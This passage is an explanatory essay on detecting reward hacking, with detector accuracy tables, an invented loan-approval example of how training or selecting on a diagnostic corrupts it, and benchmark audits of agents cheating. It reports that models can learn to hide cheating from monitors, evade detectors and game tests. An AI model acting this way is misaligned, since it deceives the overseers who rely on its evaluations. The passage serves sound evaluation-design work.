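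It is also hard to know whether a signal is really unused in training. A developer who never scores the reasoning directly may still change it by rewarding the actions that follow. Other research has found that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its cheating from it.

### How well simple diagnostics detect gaming

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested several diagnostics on policies trained by reinforcement learning in video games, simulated robots and other environments. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent of them.

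The simplest diagnostic set a limit on the ratio of the proxy reward to the true reward. Another combined six detectors, which also checked for sudden jumps in reward, unusual sequences of actions and impossible scores. The table applies their measured accuracy to 1,000 episodes, of which 213 contain reward hacking.

| Diagnostic | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 139 | 74 | 189 |
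| Six detectors combined | 174 | 39 | 48 |

More than half of the simple diagnostic's warnings were false. The combined version was clearly better, but some of its detectors need a measure of the true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward easily and accurately would have little need for a proxy. The researchers also warn that policies could learn to evade the detectors.

### A loan-approval policy with three diagnostics

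An invented example shows how using a diagnostic affects its accuracy. A lender wants borrowers to keep up repayment over three years, but it trains a policy to approve loans by rewarding it when borrowers make all their payments in the first six months. Under the lender's original policy, 8 percent of borrowers default within three years, and a quarter of those who default miss a payment in the first six months.

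The lender has three simple ways to estimate the three-year default rate:

- **Early payments.** It multiplies the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first six months by four. Training directly reduces this figure.
- **Later payments.** It looks at missed payments in months seven to twelve and scales them up. The lender uses this figure to choose one of 20 trained candidates.
- **New borrowing.** It counts borrowers who take out another loan to keep up their payments and scales up the result. The lender records this figure but does not act on it.

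The trained policies learn to favour applicants who have enough savings to make payments for a few months but too little income to keep paying for three years. Early missed payments fall from 2 to 0.5 percent of borrowers, while later defaults rise from 6 to 9.5 percent. The true default rate rises to 10 percent on average, but the early-payments diagnostic estimates it at 2 percent.

The 20 candidates differ, with true default rates that have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The later-payments and new-borrowing diagnostics are right on average, but each has an independent error of the same size. If everything follows a normal distribution, choosing the candidate with the best later-payments figure gives these average results:

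| Policy | Early payments | Later payments | New borrowing | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Average trained candidate | 2.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Chosen candidate | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

For 10,000 loans, the early-payments diagnostic implies 200 defaults, the later-payments diagnostic implies 740, and the new-borrowing diagnostic implies 870. The last figure is correct, so the new policy would cause about 70 more defaults than the original, even though the first two figures suggest it is an improvement.

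Choosing with the later-payments diagnostic still helped, because the average candidate would have caused about 130 more defaults than the chosen one.

If the errors of the later-payments diagnostic had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the new-borrowing diagnostic, the new-borrowing diagnostic would show 8.0 percent for the chosen candidate, and the lender would see no difference from the original policy. Random error can also hide the true difference of 0.7 points, because a single new-borrowing estimate is typically off by about 1 point. If that error comes only from sample size, reducing it to a quarter of a point takes 16 times as many loans.

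### Designing diagnostics and paying for them

A developer should decide before training which diagnostics to train on, which to use for choosing between candidates, and which to leave unused. Every option has drawbacks. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others when held in reserve, and that this choice affects both how well a developer can measure a policy and the cost of retraining it.

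In the loan example, the lender could choose its candidate by the average of the later-payments and new-borrowing diagnostics. Their errors would partly cancel out, and the chosen policy's true default rate would be 8.5 percent instead of 8.7. Keeping one diagnostic in reserve therefore leads to about 20 more defaults per 10,000 loans, but the lender learns from it that the new policy is worse than the old one.

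If a diagnostic must affect the policy, using it to choose between finished candidates is usually safer than training on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* sets out the reason, which follows from Bayes' rule:

```
odds that a policy is sound, given a pass
    = odds before the check × (pass rate of sound policies / pass rate of unsound ones)
```

If half of the candidate policies are sound, and sound ones pass a check twice as often as unsound ones, a candidate that passes has a 67 percent chance of being sound. Selecting candidates with the same check helps little if the training method rarely produces sound ones. If only 1 percent are sound, a pass raises the chance to just 2 percent. Training on the check can teach unsound policies to pass as often as sound ones, and a pass then gives no information.

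Developers should also measure how often a diagnostic misses known faults. *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes training models with specific faults and checking whether an evaluation detects them. Suppose a diagnostic flags 3 percent of cases, with no false alarms. If it catches 99 percent of faults, the true fault rate is about 3 percent, but if it catches only 60 percent, the true rate is 5 percent. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so this calibration can overstate the share of natural faults that the diagnostic catches.

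The AI evidence suggests including some tasks that no honest solution can pass. A pass on such a task means that the agent cheated or the check is faulty. The instructions should state what the agent must do when a test contradicts the specification, since otherwise a pass could reflect confusion rather than cheating. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because an agent can get an unearned pass without cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes passes that came from checks too weak to detect a mistake, with no good evidence that the agent had exploited them.

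Reading transcripts takes a lot of work and can miss cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, searched for cheating with an automated tool and had people confirm each case, but acknowledged that it could have missed some. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the records from one hacking benchmark. In a separate audit, Kouremetis found it in 37.1 percent of passes. The two figures cover different models and use different denominators, but the gap is a reason to distrust a low rate from a light search. NIST now advises evaluators to actively look for cheating.

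Secrecy helps keep a diagnostic out of training, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the items. The Federal Reserve is divided over the same trade-off for its stress test models.

An unused check becomes unreliable once the developer uses it to choose a policy. Suppose the lender sees the 8.7 percent from the new-borrowing diagnostic and rejects the policy. It then trains 20 more candidates of the same kind and keeps the one with the lowest new-borrowing figure. That figure will average 7.4 percent, which looks better than the original policy's 8 percent, but the true default rate will again be 8.7 percent. The lender has lost its only accurate diagnostic, so it needs fresh evidence with independent errors to judge the second policy, or must wait three years to see who repays.
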